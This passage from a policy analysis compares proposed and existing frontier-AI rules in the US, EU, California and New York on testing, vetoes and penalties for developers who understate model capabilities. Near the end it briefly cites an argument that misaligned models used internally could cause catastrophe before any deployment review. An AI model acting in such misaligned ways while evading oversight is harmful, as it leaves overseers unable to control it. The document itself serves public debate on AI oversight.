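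The harm needed to block a model is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Either bill might therefore reduce the informal power the government used in the summer of 2026.

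Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the draft for setting an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic had publicly called in June for the government to have the power to block releases, and had come under intense attack for it. But a company can want the government to have that power and still want it to be hard to use. Anthropic would also be subject to the rules it drafted, so its view of the right standard deserves the same skepticism as any other developer's. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law.

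Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft combines audits with a veto that the government can use only in an emergency. A developer would have similar reasons to understate its model's capabilities and an additional one, since a judge who saw conflicting estimates might decide the government hadn't proved its case.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

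A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so this resembles the second stage of the two-stage rule, but without the compulsory limited test that comes first. A developer that understates a danger could delay an investigation while its sales grow. If it gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which would deter a lie worth $1 billion only if the chance of discovery were at least two-thirds.

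California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

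Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended in 2026, it imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law lets an official block a model because of its capabilities. Both laws resemble Kartik's model of costly lies. A developer gains no approval by understating an AI model's capabilities, but it may avoid criticism, lawsuits and demands for stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including risk reports, outside audits and incident reports.

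### The arrangements compared

The table sets out each arrangement as of early December 2026. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This applies even to voluntary reports, so all the federal arrangements have at least this protection against false reporting.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who can test | Who can block, and on what standard | If the reviewer is late | Penalty for false statements |
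|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy (in use) | Anthropic | Anthropic and anyone it invites | Anthropic's own leadership, under thresholds it can change | Anthropic decides | None in the policy itself |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (in force) | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | Nobody under the order | The developer can proceed | General federal law |
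| American AI Security Act (in committee) | Developers of covered models | NSA | Government, if the developer hasn't carried out the NSA's recommendations | The developer can deploy | General federal law at least |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (in committee) | Developers of advanced models | Department of Energy | Deployment is illegal for a developer that won't take part | No deadline for finishing a test | General federal law at least |
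| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Deployment doesn't wait, and a provisional order lapses within 45 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | The largest developers | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for a near-term risk of mass harm | Deployment doesn't wait | General federal law at least |
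| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission and experts it appoints | European Commission, where necessary and appropriate | Deployment doesn't wait | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Developers and anyone they hire | Nobody | No review before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
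| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Developers and anyone they hire | Nobody | No review before release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The case for a mandatory veto

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and the harm may fall on people who have no say in the release. Gottheimer also thinks that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA knows about attack methods that a private tester can't legally see, so it could recognise some dangerous capabilities that METR or a licensed verifier would miss.

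A veto must also come before release to work on a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. Fines would also be inadequate if the damage exceeded what the company owns.

Requiring the reviewer's approval before release also gives the developer a reason to answer questions, provide good access and show whatever reassuring evidence it has. If release goes ahead by default, the developer is better off when the reviewer knows little, so only reporting duties and penalties push it to share information.

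### The case against

Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, told Miller that a central agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow the industry badly. He thought holding back leading AI tools for several weeks would probably harm American innovation. A delay also harms safety when companies need the new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Mowshowitz answers that Krishnan was defending a system in which the White House already delayed models, but without published rules. On that view, the realistic choice is between a veto with known standards and one without. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had just come out after a White House delay, which Mowshowitz called annoying but not a disaster.

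A more serious objection is that safety is hard to prove. Tests can reveal a capability but can't rule one out, so a developer that has to prove safety lacks the kind of evidence a government could use to prove danger. A strict reviewer might block nearly everything, and one under pressure to approve might accept a weak report because no strong one exists. Jurkovic and colleagues had to rely mainly on the limits of the July models' capabilities, an argument that will be less useful to a reviewer as models improve.

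A veto also gives a developer's staff a reason to be guarded with the reviewer. Anthropic's staff could speak fairly freely to METR because METR couldn't stop a release, but they might have consulted a lawyer before speaking to the NSA. Compulsory access and penalties can replace some of that openness, but they work better for obtaining documents than for learning about doubts that nobody has written down. Keeping an outside reviewer without a veto alongside the official one might preserve some of the openness, provided the government couldn't demand the outside reviewer's notes.

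A veto over deployment may also come too late. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the forms of misalignment it considered were more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use. For months before a company applies to release a model, that model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. The American AI Security Act would do little about that period, because its review begins when the developer is ready to deploy. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but its regular reports on such use may be up to three months apart, or longer if the government agrees. By August, Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each report would have to cover more progress than the last.
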